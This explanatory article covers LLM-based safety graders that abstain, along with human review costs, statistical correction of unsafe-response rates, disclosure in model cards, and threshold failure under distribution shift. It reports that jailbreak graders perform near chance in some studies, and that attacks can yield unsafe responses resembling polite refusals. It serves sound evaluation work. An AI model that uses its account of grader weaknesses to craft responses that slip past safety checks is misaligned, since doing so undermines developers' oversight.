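Sometimes the same grader can settle an item once it has more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues have a grader first judge a factual answer from memory. If the grader is too uncertain, the pipeline searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks for a new verdict. A separate threshold determines whether the pipeline accepts the new verdict or abstains.

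The table shows how much the search raised coverage when Qwen3-8B was the grader and the limit on its error rate was 20%.

| Question set | Answers by Qwen3-8B, no search | With search | Answers by Llama-3.1-70B, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

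On three of the four question sets, the search helped much less when the larger model wrote the answers. The results also depend on a generous error limit. With a 5% limit, no combination of grader, question set and answering model had coverage above 21%, even with the search.

The grader's uncertainty rose after the search for more evidence on 14% to 29% of items, so the new verdict needs its own threshold. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later, many of the top pages were different, but error rates stayed within the limits and coverage changed little.

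The evidence for the error limits has two weaknesses. First, the proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the main method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. Second, in the main results, a small language model decided which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers, so its mistakes are treated as correct labels.

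Badshah and colleagues describe the items that remain uncertain as flagged for human review, but they removed these items from the evaluation and nobody reviewed them. The experiment therefore measures how far a search can reduce the number of items that need human review, but not how well people would handle the rest.

In a safety evaluation, the missing evidence is more often in the developer's own records, such as an agent's logs, than on the web. Giving the grader this evidence may not correct its verdict. Alloula and colleagues found that safety graders could learn from added information but rarely changed their verdicts when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. If a log shows that the files an agent deleted were its own temporary copies, and the grader still fails the response, the developer should give the item to a person.

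### The cost of reviewers' mistakes

The thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 rest on the assumption that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they pass a share u of the unsafe responses they read and fail a share s of the safe ones. For a response that is unsafe with probability p, the expected cost of a review is then

C_R + p·u·C_FP + (1 − p)·s·C_FF

The developer's costs are 100 for a false pass, 10 for a false failure and 2 for a review. If reviewers pass 10% of unsafe responses and fail 5% of safe ones, the expected cost is

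2 + 10p + 0.5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 9.5p

Passing the response without a review has an expected cost of 100p, so review is cheaper than passing when

100p > 2.5 + 9.5p, or p > 2.5/90.5 ≈ 0.03

Failing it without a review has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so review is cheaper than failing when

10(1 − p) > 2.5 + 9.5p, or p < 7.5/19.5 ≈ 0.38

The abstention range therefore shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.38. For any set of costs, it is

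(C_R + s·C_FF) / ((1 − u)·C_FP + s·C_FF) < p < ((1 − s)·C_FF − C_R) / ((1 − s)·C_FF + u·C_FP)

| Probability that the response is unsafe | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of a perfect review | Cost of a realistic review | Cheapest action with realistic reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 2 | 2.7 | Pass |
| 0.06 | 6 | 9.4 | 2 | 3.1 | Review |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | Review |
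| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 7.3 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 10.1 | Fail |

The upper limit moves much further than the lower one because a review can turn a correct fail into a false pass. At p = 0.80, failing the response without a review risks only a false failure, with an expected loss of 2. Sending it to a reviewer creates an 8% chance that an unsafe response passes, which adds 8 to the expected loss. At p = 0.02, few responses are unsafe, so the same reviewer's errors add only 0.7. The upper limit would be 0.40 if reviewers passed 10% of unsafe responses but never failed a safe one, and 0.79 if they failed 5% of safe responses but never passed an unsafe one.

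Reviewing the developer's 100 abstained items is still worthwhile, but it saves less. Reviewers would be expected to wrongly pass 1.5 of them and wrongly fail about four, which raises the evaluation's total cost from 680 to about 870, compared with 1,300 without any review. Most of the remaining saving comes from the 69 doubtful passes, where a review now saves 5.4 on average. For the 31 doubtful fails, the average saving drops from 5.1 to 1.8, and any that are more than 38% likely to be unsafe should stay as fails.

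A second reader can widen the range again. Suppose another person rereads every response that the first reviewer passes, and the developer accepts the response only if both pass it. If the two make mistakes independently, only 1% of unsafe responses get through, and the upper limit rises to about 0.62. The second reading is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.21. But two readers can easily make the same mistake, for instance when neither knows a slang term, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

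### How accurate people are on hard cases

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary items can be a poor predictor of their accuracy on abstained ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. People had to decide whether each photograph showed an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on a broad set of photographs. On photographs that a model had deferred to people, 198 online participants were right only 58.4% of the time when given no information about the model.

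The two groups were different people, and Bondi and colleagues had chosen the hard photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half of them. Even so, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume people can resolve whatever a model can't. When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, the latter no better than a coin flip.

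Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy. Going by the published averages, participants were right about 56% of the time when they saw only the prediction, and about 59% when they also learned that the model had deferred.

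The predictions lowered accuracy most when they were wrong. On those photographs, participants were 41.9% accurate when they saw only the prediction and 50.6% accurate in the other conditions. Correct predictions raised accuracy by less, because participants already agreed with the model more often on the photographs it got right. Predictions also influenced participants more when they were unsure, raising agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points among low-confidence answers and 4.5 points among high-confidence ones.

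A safety developer should therefore tell reviewers that the grader abstained but hide its verdict, and any written reasoning, until they have recorded their own. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other datasets or more expert reviewers, so the developer should test both showing and hiding the verdict with its own staff.

The next table applies the developer's costs to different levels of reviewer accuracy. The third row uses the 81.5% agreement among annotators on the items where Jung and colleagues' pipeline abstained. For that row and the two below it, the calculation assumes reviewers are equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses.

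| Reviewers | Error rate | Abstain between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| The developer's assumption | 10% on unsafe responses, 5% on safe ones | 0.03 and 0.38 |
| Annotators in Jung and colleagues' study | 18.5% | 0.05 and 0.23 |
| Participants in Bondi and colleagues' study, told of the deferral | 38.1% | 0.088 and 0.095 |
| The same participants, told nothing | 41.6% | Never |

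Neither study involved safety labels, so the bottom three rows only show how quickly review becomes less worthwhile as reviewer accuracy falls. If reviewers were right about 60% of the time, the developer would have almost no reason to send them abstained cases.

To measure its own reviewers, the developer can have several experts settle the verdicts on a set of abstained items and then mix those items into the normal queue. Easy items would make the reviewers look better than they are. The set also needs plenty of unsafe responses, because the upper limit depends mostly on how many of them the reviewers pass. If the reviewers pass five of 50 unsafe responses, the estimated rate is 10%, but the binomial upper bound at 90% confidence is about 18%. At 18%, the upper limit would be 0.27 instead of 0.38.

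The cost of review also depends on the material. Bondi and colleagues paid £7 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes, including instructions, or about 9 pence per photograph. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word agent transcript. At the same rate of pay, that would cost £9 to £14, more than 100 times as much as a photograph, and experts in cybersecurity or biology would charge more.

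### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends an item to a human reviewer when the grader's confidence is low, even if the reviewer is unlikely to do better. Learning to defer, in its simplest form, sends an item to the reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the grader to judge it correctly.

Bondi and colleagues used a simple rule to choose which photographs to defer to people. They deferred photographs whose model scores fell within one interval where people had been more accurate than the model, and picked the interval that gave the highest combined accuracy without exceeding a cap on deferrals. The model was right on 97.2% of photographs and individual people on 96.1%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%, because they made many of their mistakes on different photographs. People who are less accurate than a model on average can therefore still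 improve the result, if the pipeline sends them the items they judge more accurately than the model does.

More advanced methods train a model both to predict and to decide when to defer. When the two kinds of error have different costs, the developer can get much of the benefit of these methods by estimating u and s separately for each kind of item. Suppose a self-harm response and a chemistry response are each 20% likely to be unsafe, and failing either one without a review has an expected cost of 8. If reviewers pass 5% of unsafe self-harm responses and fail 5% of safe ones, a review has an expected cost of 3.4 and is worthwhile. If they pass 40% of unsafe chemistry responses and fail 20% of safe ones, a review has an expected cost of 11.6, so the developer should fail the response or have a chemist review it.

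Learning to defer needs more labels than an ordinary threshold does. For each item, the developer needs the grader's decision, a typical reviewer's decision and the right answer. Old reviewer labels can also be misleading. The photograph experiment showed that a one-line message can change people's accuracy, whereas most earlier work assumed that people behave the same way with a model as they do alone. The developer should collect the reviewers' labels under the conditions they will work in.

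### Queues and limited capacity

Clegg and colleagues note that human review quickly becomes a bottleneck in pipelines that include it. One reviewer spending two minutes on each of the developer's 100 items could finish in under four hours. If each item were a transcript that took 40 minutes to review, the same queue would take about 67 hours. The developer should therefore estimate the size of the queue from a small trial before setting a release date.

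When a grader runs continuously, the queue of abstained cases can grow long even if reviewers can keep up on average. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average delay in days is one divided by the daily review capacity minus the daily arrivals. If reviewers can handle 60 items a day and 50 arrive, the average item takes a tenth of a day. At 59 arrivals a day it takes a full day, and at 60 or more the backlog grows without limit. Spare capacity matters most where a delay can do harm. OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, for example, pages people who can stop a task while it is running.

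Rushing reviewers can be worse than leaving items unread. Suppose they spend half as long on each item and therefore pass 20% of unsafe responses instead of 10%. Reviewing one of the developer's doubtful fails would then lead to an average loss of 7.2, slightly more than the 7.1 from leaving the fail as it is. If time is short, the developer should have reviewers read the doubtful passes carefully, and should keep the doubtful fails, marked as unreviewed.

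### Human review in system cards

AI companies disclose some human review of automated safety results, but usually without the numbers needed to judge it. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) reports that staff review flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for an earlier model, contains the same statement word for word.

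The statement groups false positives, which are grader errors, with violations that are real but not egregious. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card reports that the automated measure of unsafe responses across several languages rose by 5.4 percentage points from the previous model. Without a count of false positives, readers can't tell how much of that increase came from grading errors.

Anthropic had internal policy experts read transcripts from each area of its tests of Fable 5.1 and describe how the model's behaviour had changed. They found, for example, that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. These descriptions are more informative about the model than a pass rate, but in its discussion of harmful requests Anthropic doesn't report how often the experts agreed with the automated grader. In its discussion of safe completions for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives automated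 results and doesn't describe any human review of the graded responses.

Google DeepMind's description covers only flagged content, and reviewing only fails can't catch false passes. If the developer's staff reviewed all 70 of its fails without error, they would clear 30 safe responses, and the reported unsafe rate would fall from 7% to 4%, below the true 5%. The ten false passes would remain, and the total cost would be 1,140. If equally accurate reviewers checked the 100 abstained items instead, the total cost would drop to 680, because most of those items are doubtful passes.

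## Reporting a safety result when some cases have no verdict

Reviewers may not finish the queue before the developer has to report a result. Suppose the developer tests a new version of its model on another 1,000 harmful requests, with the same 6% limit for release. The grader passes 840 responses, fails 60 and abstains on 100.

### Bounds and a random sample

The easiest calculation leaves out the 100 abstentions and divides 60 fails by 900 verdicts, which gives 6.7%. This amounts to assuming that about seven of the abstained responses are unsafe. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 6% (60 in 1,000), if all 100 are safe, to 16% (160 in 1,000), if all 100 are unsafe. The true rate is within this range as long as the issued verdicts are right. The range is always as wide as the abstention rate, so a pipeline that abstained on 40% of items would have bounds 40 percentage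 points apart.

Now suppose reviewers read a random 50 of the 100 responses that have no verdict and find 20 unsafe. The best estimate is that 40 of the 100 are unsafe, which brings the total number of unsafe responses to 100 and the rate to 10%. The bounds narrow to 8% and 13% because only 50 responses still have no verdict. If the developer relies on the sample being random, it can give a narrower range. A 95% confidence interval for the number of unsafe responses among the 100 runs from about 30 to 50, so the overall rate is probably between 9% and 11%.

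This estimate depends on the 50 being drawn at random. If reviewers start with the items where review helps most, the developer has to weight the results, as it does with enriched sampling. Suppose they read the top 30 and find 18 unsafe, then read a random 20 of the other 70 and find five unsafe. The estimate is 18 + 5 × 70/20, or about 36 unsafe responses. Pooling the two groups without weighting would give 46.

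Abstained responses differ from the rest because the pipeline selects them by their estimated chance of being unsafe. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80, that chance is at least 2% for every abstained response and lower for every pass. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data. They ask how accurate a classifier would have been if it had never abstained, and point out that its accuracy on accepted items measures this only if it abstains at random. If it always abstains on certain inputs, its verdicts provide no information about its accuracy on those inputs, which could be arbitrarily low.

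A developer estimating the rate of unsafe responses has the same problem as one estimating a grader's accuracy. A grader with a fixed threshold never gives a verdict on items below it, so grading another 10,000 responses wouldn't help. Reviewing a random sample of the abstained items would, because every item then has a known chance of getting a label.

### Correcting the issued verdicts

The 10% takes the grader's 900 verdicts at face value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a raw rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the grader fails, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If q is the reported rate, the corrected rate is

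p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier equation for the reported rate, solved for p. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 on items where it issues a verdict. Then

p = (0.067 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 0.056

About 51 of the 900 responses are therefore unsafe, not 60. Adding the estimated 40 among the abstentions gives 91, so the overall rate falls from 10% to about 9.1%. A developer that corrected the verdicts but left out the abstentions would report 5.6% and release the model.

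The developer has to measure both error rates on accepted items only, because abstention removes many of the grader's mistakes. In the developer's first evaluation, the grader's sensitivity was 80% over all 1,000 responses but 89% over the 900 it accepted, and its specificity rose from 96.8% to 99.1%. The grader failed 39 of the 900 accepted responses, and 35 of the 900 were actually unsafe. The formula gives the correct unsafe rate, 3.9%, when it uses the error rates for accepted items, but 1.5% when it uses those for all items.

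A confidence interval has to cover two sources of chance, the responses in the test and the labelled items used to measure the grader. Write S₁ for sensitivity, S₀ for specificity, n for the number of verdicts, and L₁ and L₀ for the numbers of labelled unsafe and safe items. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·S₀(1 − S₀)/L₀ + p²·S₁(1 − S₁)/L₁] / (S₁ + S₀ − 1)²

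The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the estimate's variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary items to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With 100 labelled unsafe items and 400 safe ones, the interval for the 900 responses runs from 3.0% to 8.3%. Adding the uncertainty from the sample of abstentions gives an interval of roughly 6% to 12% for the overall rate.

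In this example, uncertainty about specificity contributes about 12 times as much to the variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, because nearly all the responses are safe. Under the rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing a labelling budget, an evaluator would label about five safe items for each unsafe one. An evaluator who wants to set a limit on missed harm needs to label more unsafe items than safe ones.

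### Estimating a rate without abstention

If the developer wants only the rate of unsafe responses, it doesn't need the grader to abstain. It could have people label a random 200 responses and report the share that are unsafe. It can often get a more precise estimate by combining those labels with the grader's verdicts on the remaining responses, which is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. The developer takes the grader's unsafe rate on the unlabelled responses and subtracts the amount by which the grader's rate exceeds the human rate on the labelled ones.

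In the developer's first evaluation, the grader had to judge every response and marked 7% as unsafe. In a random sample of 200 responses, reviewers would typically find six safe responses that the grader had marked unsafe and two unsafe responses that it had passed. The grader therefore overcounts unsafe responses by four per 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is 5%.

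Correcting the average doesn't necessarily make it more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for several methods. The table applies these formulas to the developer's grader, with 200 random human labels and 800 responses that only the grader has judged.

| Method | Standard error | Random human labels that would give the same precision |
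|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2.1 points | 105 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 points | 170 |
| Human labels alone | 1.5 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuning | 1.2 points | 305 |

The first two methods give worse estimates than ignoring the grader. The grader is wrong on 4% of responses when only 5% are unsafe, so its errors add almost as much noise as its verdicts remove. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by the weight that minimises the estimate's variance, here about 0.45. A useless grader would get a weight near zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

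Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is above 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. The developer's grader scores 0.43, so it only just qualifies despite being right 96% of the time. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for safety grading, because if 5% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 15 would include no unsafe ones 46% of the time.

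The sensitivity and specificity correction is still better when the share of unsafe responses differs between the labelled set and the test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased, while the correction stays valid as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both sets. If half of the developer's 200 labelled responses were unsafe, prediction-powered inference would turn the 7% into about 15%. A developer with a reusable labelled set full of attacks should use the sensitivity and specificity correction, and one that labels a random part of each new test should use PPI++.

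The cost of the grader matters too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive when people should simply label everything, if the alternative is prediction-powered inference without tuning. For yes-or-no labels, the grader's error rate has to be below

p(1 − p) · C_R / (C_R + C_G)

where C_G is the cost of one grader verdict. If a verdict costs a twentieth as much as a review, the limit for the developer is 4.5%. Its grader, at 4%, is just good enough, but people should still label about half of the responses.

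### Labelling where the grader is unsure

A random sample spends most of its labels on easy refusals. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed labelling items more often where the model is uncertain. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, adapted this to language models that state their confidence, and called the result confidence-driven inference. For a rate, the estimate is

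(1/n) Σ [λgᵢ + (hᵢ − λgᵢ)·ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where gᵢ is the grader's verdict on item i (1 for unsafe), hᵢ is the human label, πᵢ is the probability that item i goes to a person, and ξᵢ is 1 if it did go and 0 otherwise. The weight λ does the same job as in PPI++. Dividing by πᵢ makes up for the items that nobody labelled, so the average comes out right even when the grader is biased.

The best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error. This rule assigns reviewers differently than abstention would. For the developer's new version, about 2.7% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. If the grader passed all 100 abstained responses, about 40% of those passes would be wrong. The square roots differ by a factor of nearly four, so each abstained item should be about four times as likely to get a label as each accepted one. But there are nine times as many accepted items, so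 out of 100 human labels, about 30 should go to abstentions and 70 to verdicts that the pipeline would have issued without review.

With those 100 labels, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. It would be 2.6 if the labels were spread evenly over all 1,000 responses, and 2.9 with 100 random human labels and no grader. If the goal is to correct individual verdicts, the reviewers should still read the abstentions first.

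Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on text about politeness, global warming and political bias, with labels and stated confidence from GPT-4o. Across five estimates, the method made 500 human labels worth between 30% and 319% more than the same number used alone. Without correction, GPT-4o's labels for headlines about global warming produced 90% intervals that contained the right answer in none of 100 trials, and an estimated effect in the wrong direction. GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on the others, so decent agreement is not enough to make uncorrected labels reliable.

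The method depends on a confidence score that predicts errors. If a confident pass has a 7.8% chance of review, as in the developer's example, each false pass that reviewers find counts as 13 and moves the estimate by 1.3 points. A grader that makes many errors at high confidence will give very unstable estimates, a problem that *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also describes. Tuning λ protects against bad verdicts, but it can't undo a bad choice of which items to label. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning the labelling probabilities from data and restricting them to smooth functions of the uncertainty score. A developer without such a tool can mix in some uniform sampling, so that no πᵢ gets very small.

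### Comparing models with different abstention rates

Suppose the developer is choosing between its new version, A, and an alternative, B. For simplicity, assume that every issued verdict is right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 840 | 900 |
| Fails | 60 | 80 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 20 |
| Unsafe rate without abstentions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Bounds | 6% to 16% | 8% to 10% |
| Unsafe responses among the abstentions | 40 | 5 |
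| Unsafe rate with abstentions resolved | 10% | 8.5% |

Model A looks safer than Model B if the developer drops the abstentions, but B turns out to be safer once people have read the cases the grader abstained on. The bounds on the two models' failure rates overlap, so the developer can at least see that the fails alone can't settle the comparison. Dropping abstentions could even let a model get a better score by writing responses that are hard to grade.

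A grader is likely to abstain at different rates on different models' answers. Even with a web search, every grader that Badshah and colleagues tried had lower coverage on the larger model's answers. They attribute this to the answers being more varied and taking more knowledge to judge. The grader's instructions also affect the abstention rate. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are real, changing the prompt's wording raised Claude Sonnet's share of "uncertain" verdicts from 2.0% to 8.7%. The developer should use the same prompt and thresholds for both models and resolve the abstentions for each.

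Comparing results only on items where both sides have a verdict can still mislead, because the excluded items may be the ones that matter. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, made this kind of comparison between a grader that read an AI agent's transcript and one that inspected the files and settings the agent left behind. In tests with a web browser, the transcript grader caught five of 22 harms and the other grader caught 21. These counts cover only the 49 of 75 runs on which both graders gave a verdict.

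Correcting each model's rate can introduce another error if the grader judges one model more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero.

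This happened because the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each model identified the direction of the gap correctly but estimated it at 14.9 points, about three times too large. The developer should therefore label some responses from every model it compares, and make a weaker claim when the denominator is small or differs between models.

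### Point estimate or upper bound

The developer has only an estimate of the true rate to compare with its 6% limit. It could release the model if the estimate is 6% or lower, or only if the upper bound of a confidence interval is below 6%. The new version's estimate is 9.1% and its 95% one-sided upper bound is about 11%, so the developer would delay it under either rule. If nobody had read any of the cases where the grader abstained, the developer would have had to use an upper bound of at least 16%.

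The rules disagree about the first version, whose corrected rate was 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up this decision as a statistical test. They assume that the model is over the limit unless the evidence shows otherwise, and allow a fixed risk, such as 5%, of approving a model that is. The first step is to translate the limit into the share of fails that the grader would produce. With the first evaluation's error rates, a true rate of 6% would appear as 7.8% fails:

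0.032 + (0.80 − 0.032) × 0.06 ≈ 0.078

The grader failed 7.0% of the responses, so the point-estimate rule releases the model. Feng and colleagues then subtract a margin for chance in the test responses and in the measured error rates. If the developer measured those rates on 100 unsafe and 400 safe responses, the margin is 2.0 points, and the model passes only if the grader fails fewer than 5.8% of its responses. The first version doesn't pass. A model would need a true unsafe rate of about 3.4% to have an even chance of passing.

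This standard is strict enough to hold back some models that are under the limit. Even if people had labelled all 1,000 responses perfectly and found 50 unsafe, the upper bound would be 6.3%. The developer can shrink the margin by collecting more data. With 10,000 graded responses and 4,000 labelled safe ones, the cut-off would rise to just above 7.0%, and the first version would narrowly pass.

The upper bound is still the better rule for a release, because under the point-estimate rule, a model that should fail is more likely to pass if the test is small. Suppose 7% of a model's responses are unsafe and the labels are perfect. The point-estimate rule would approve the model about 12% of the time in a test with 1,000 responses, and 44% of the time with 100. With an upper bound, a small test makes approval harder. The point estimate is reasonable for choosing which version to work on next,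 because a mistake there is easy to reverse.

### What to disclose

Readers can't tell from a single percentage how many cases had no verdict. *HALLMARK* shows how much a score can depend on abstentions. One citation checker detected 82.0% of bad citations when it had to judge every entry, and 99.2% when it could abstain on the roughly 14% of entries it couldn't verify. Both figures are correct, but readers also need the coverage, or the share of entries judged, to understand what the tool can do.

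A report should also break coverage down by slice. If the grader abstained on 30 of 100 Korean responses and 70 of the other 900, coverage is 90% overall but 70% in Korean, so the safety claim for Korean users depends much more on the reviewers.

The developer should also report why the grader abstained. Setia and colleagues report coverage next to the share of harms caught, and separately count the runs in which a grader finished normally, reached its step limit, used up its budget or crashed. They also distinguish a grader that stopped early from one that finished but never saw the evidence it needed. The report should also include verdicts that are missing by accident. *AbstentionBench*, for example, leaves items with an invalid correctness verdict out of its accuracy figures, so readers need to know how many there were.

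Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, which method produced it, whether each model had its own labelled set, and which sources of chance the interval covers. For the developer's new version, the disclosure could look like this:

| Figure | New version |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 900 of 1,000 responses (90%), but 70 of 100 in Korean |
| Abstentions by reason | 64 close calls, 24 with missing evidence, 12 with no rule in the policy |
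| How the developer resolved them | Staff fetched the missing evidence and wrote the missing rule. Reviewers then read a random 50 and found 20 unsafe. The other 50 remain open. |
| Error rates among issued verdicts | Sensitivity 85% on 100 labelled unsafe responses, specificity 98% on 400 labelled safe ones |
| Probable errors | About 8 of the 840 passes and 17 of the 60 fails |
| Unsafe rate before review | Between 6% and 16%, if the issued verdicts are right |
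| Unsafe rate after review and correction | 9.1%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 12% |

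## Noticing when the thresholds have stopped working

The developer set error limits by testing its thresholds on labelled responses, and those limits hold only for new responses drawn from the same population. A new attack method, a different model under test, a rewritten policy or an extra harm category changes that population. The grader keeps using the same thresholds, but the developer no longer knows how many of its verdicts are wrong.

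Sometimes the error rate rises only because the mix of cases has changed. In the earlier example of 900 accepted verdicts, the grader was wrong on 0.5% of the fraud cases and 8% of the self-harm cases, or 1.3% overall. If the next evaluation has equal numbers of each, the overall error rate rises to about 4.3%, although the grader is no worse at either. The developer can predict this without new labels by reweighting the two error rates to match the new mix.

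Reweighting doesn't help when the same score starts to mean something different. A new attack may produce unsafe responses that look like polite refusals, so that responses scored 0.01 are unsafe far more often than before. After a policy change, a pass can become wrong even if the response and its score stay the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that image graders, like the text graders in earlier tests, don't consistently revise their verdicts when the policy changes.

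### How often error limits fail after a change

Shihab and Afrin (*CS-WCP*, 2026) built conformal prediction sets for eight language-model judges on one kind of task and applied them to another. The sets should have contained the right label at least 90% of the time, but they fell short in 128 of 336 transfers. A repair that allows for uncertainty about the new mix of items cut the number of shortfalls to 48, mostly by abstaining. It narrowed the answer to a single label on at most 13% of items.

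This problem provably has no general solution without new labels. If the relationship between items and labels can change arbitrarily, a method that still guarantees 90% coverage can return a single label on at most 20% of items.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between datasets for models that extract names or answer questions. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a model is wrong on a share μ of items and the limit is α, it must abstain on at least

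(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, even if its confidence ranks errors perfectly. If an attack raised the error rate of the developer's grader from 4% to 30%, a 2% limit would require it to abstain on at least 29% of responses. A method that kept learning from new labels broke the limit in none of the 16 transfers, but it needed the right answer for every item, including those on which it abstained.

Thresholds don't always fail, though. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose among fixed options on data that differed from their labelled set. With a 10% limit, thresholds on the largest probability failed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, while thresholds on a learned error score failed in 3 to 5. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector of attacks that unfold over several turns, mostly kept its guarantee on three attack strategies it had not seen before. A better score makes failure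 less likely, but the developer still needs labels to know whether its own thresholds have stopped working.

### Graders close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies what happens when both the attack and the tested model vary. It took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and put them to four open-weight models using five methods, one of which was asking directly. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that a grader called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, using a five-point scale where 3 or more counted as harmful.

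People agreed with StrongREJECT on only 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. It also says that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which is possible only if most were harmless.)

The study then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the responses. Half the responses for each combination of attack and model were harmful, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Overall accuracies for individual graders included 51%, 54% and 59%. When the attack was simply to ask, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC of another grader, JailJudge, for separating harmful responses from harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

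These errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. In one comparison, an attack that generates a very large number of responses appeared the most successful, but it was the least successful once the study corrected for responses that graders had wrongly called harmful.

The study's sampling method makes graders look worse than they would on ordinary responses. Suppose a second grader gives the same verdicts as the developer's grader, so it is right on 960 of 1,000 responses. If people label only the 70 responses that the developer's grader failed, the second grader is right on 40 of them, or 57%. If they balance the sample by keeping 30 unsafe responses and 30 safe ones, its accuracy is 50%. A grader can therefore do no better than chance on such a sample and still be highly accurate overall.

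The study also provides little evidence about false passes in general, because nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT had passed. Some disagreements may also come from different policies, since the human labellers counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't have worked. The results still cast doubt on reported attack success rates, because those rates count only responses that a grader called harmful.

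### Abstaining on a whole slice

If the grader's score carries no information about which responses in a slice are unsafe, each response's probability of being unsafe is the slice's base rate. Here that is 0.22, which falls within both the developer's abstention range of 0.02 to 0.80 and the narrower range of 0.03 to 0.38 for reviewers who make mistakes. The pipeline should therefore abstain on the whole slice. A stricter confidence threshold would reduce the number of verdicts but leave their error rate unchanged.

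To find out whether a slice is this bad, the developer needs both safe and unsafe labeled responses. With 50 of each, a grader that can't tell them apart would have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so anything below 0.61 is weak evidence that the score works. At a base rate of 22%, finding 50 unsafe responses takes about 230 labels. Even with a higher AUROC, the slice still needs a threshold that meets the error limit before grading can resume.

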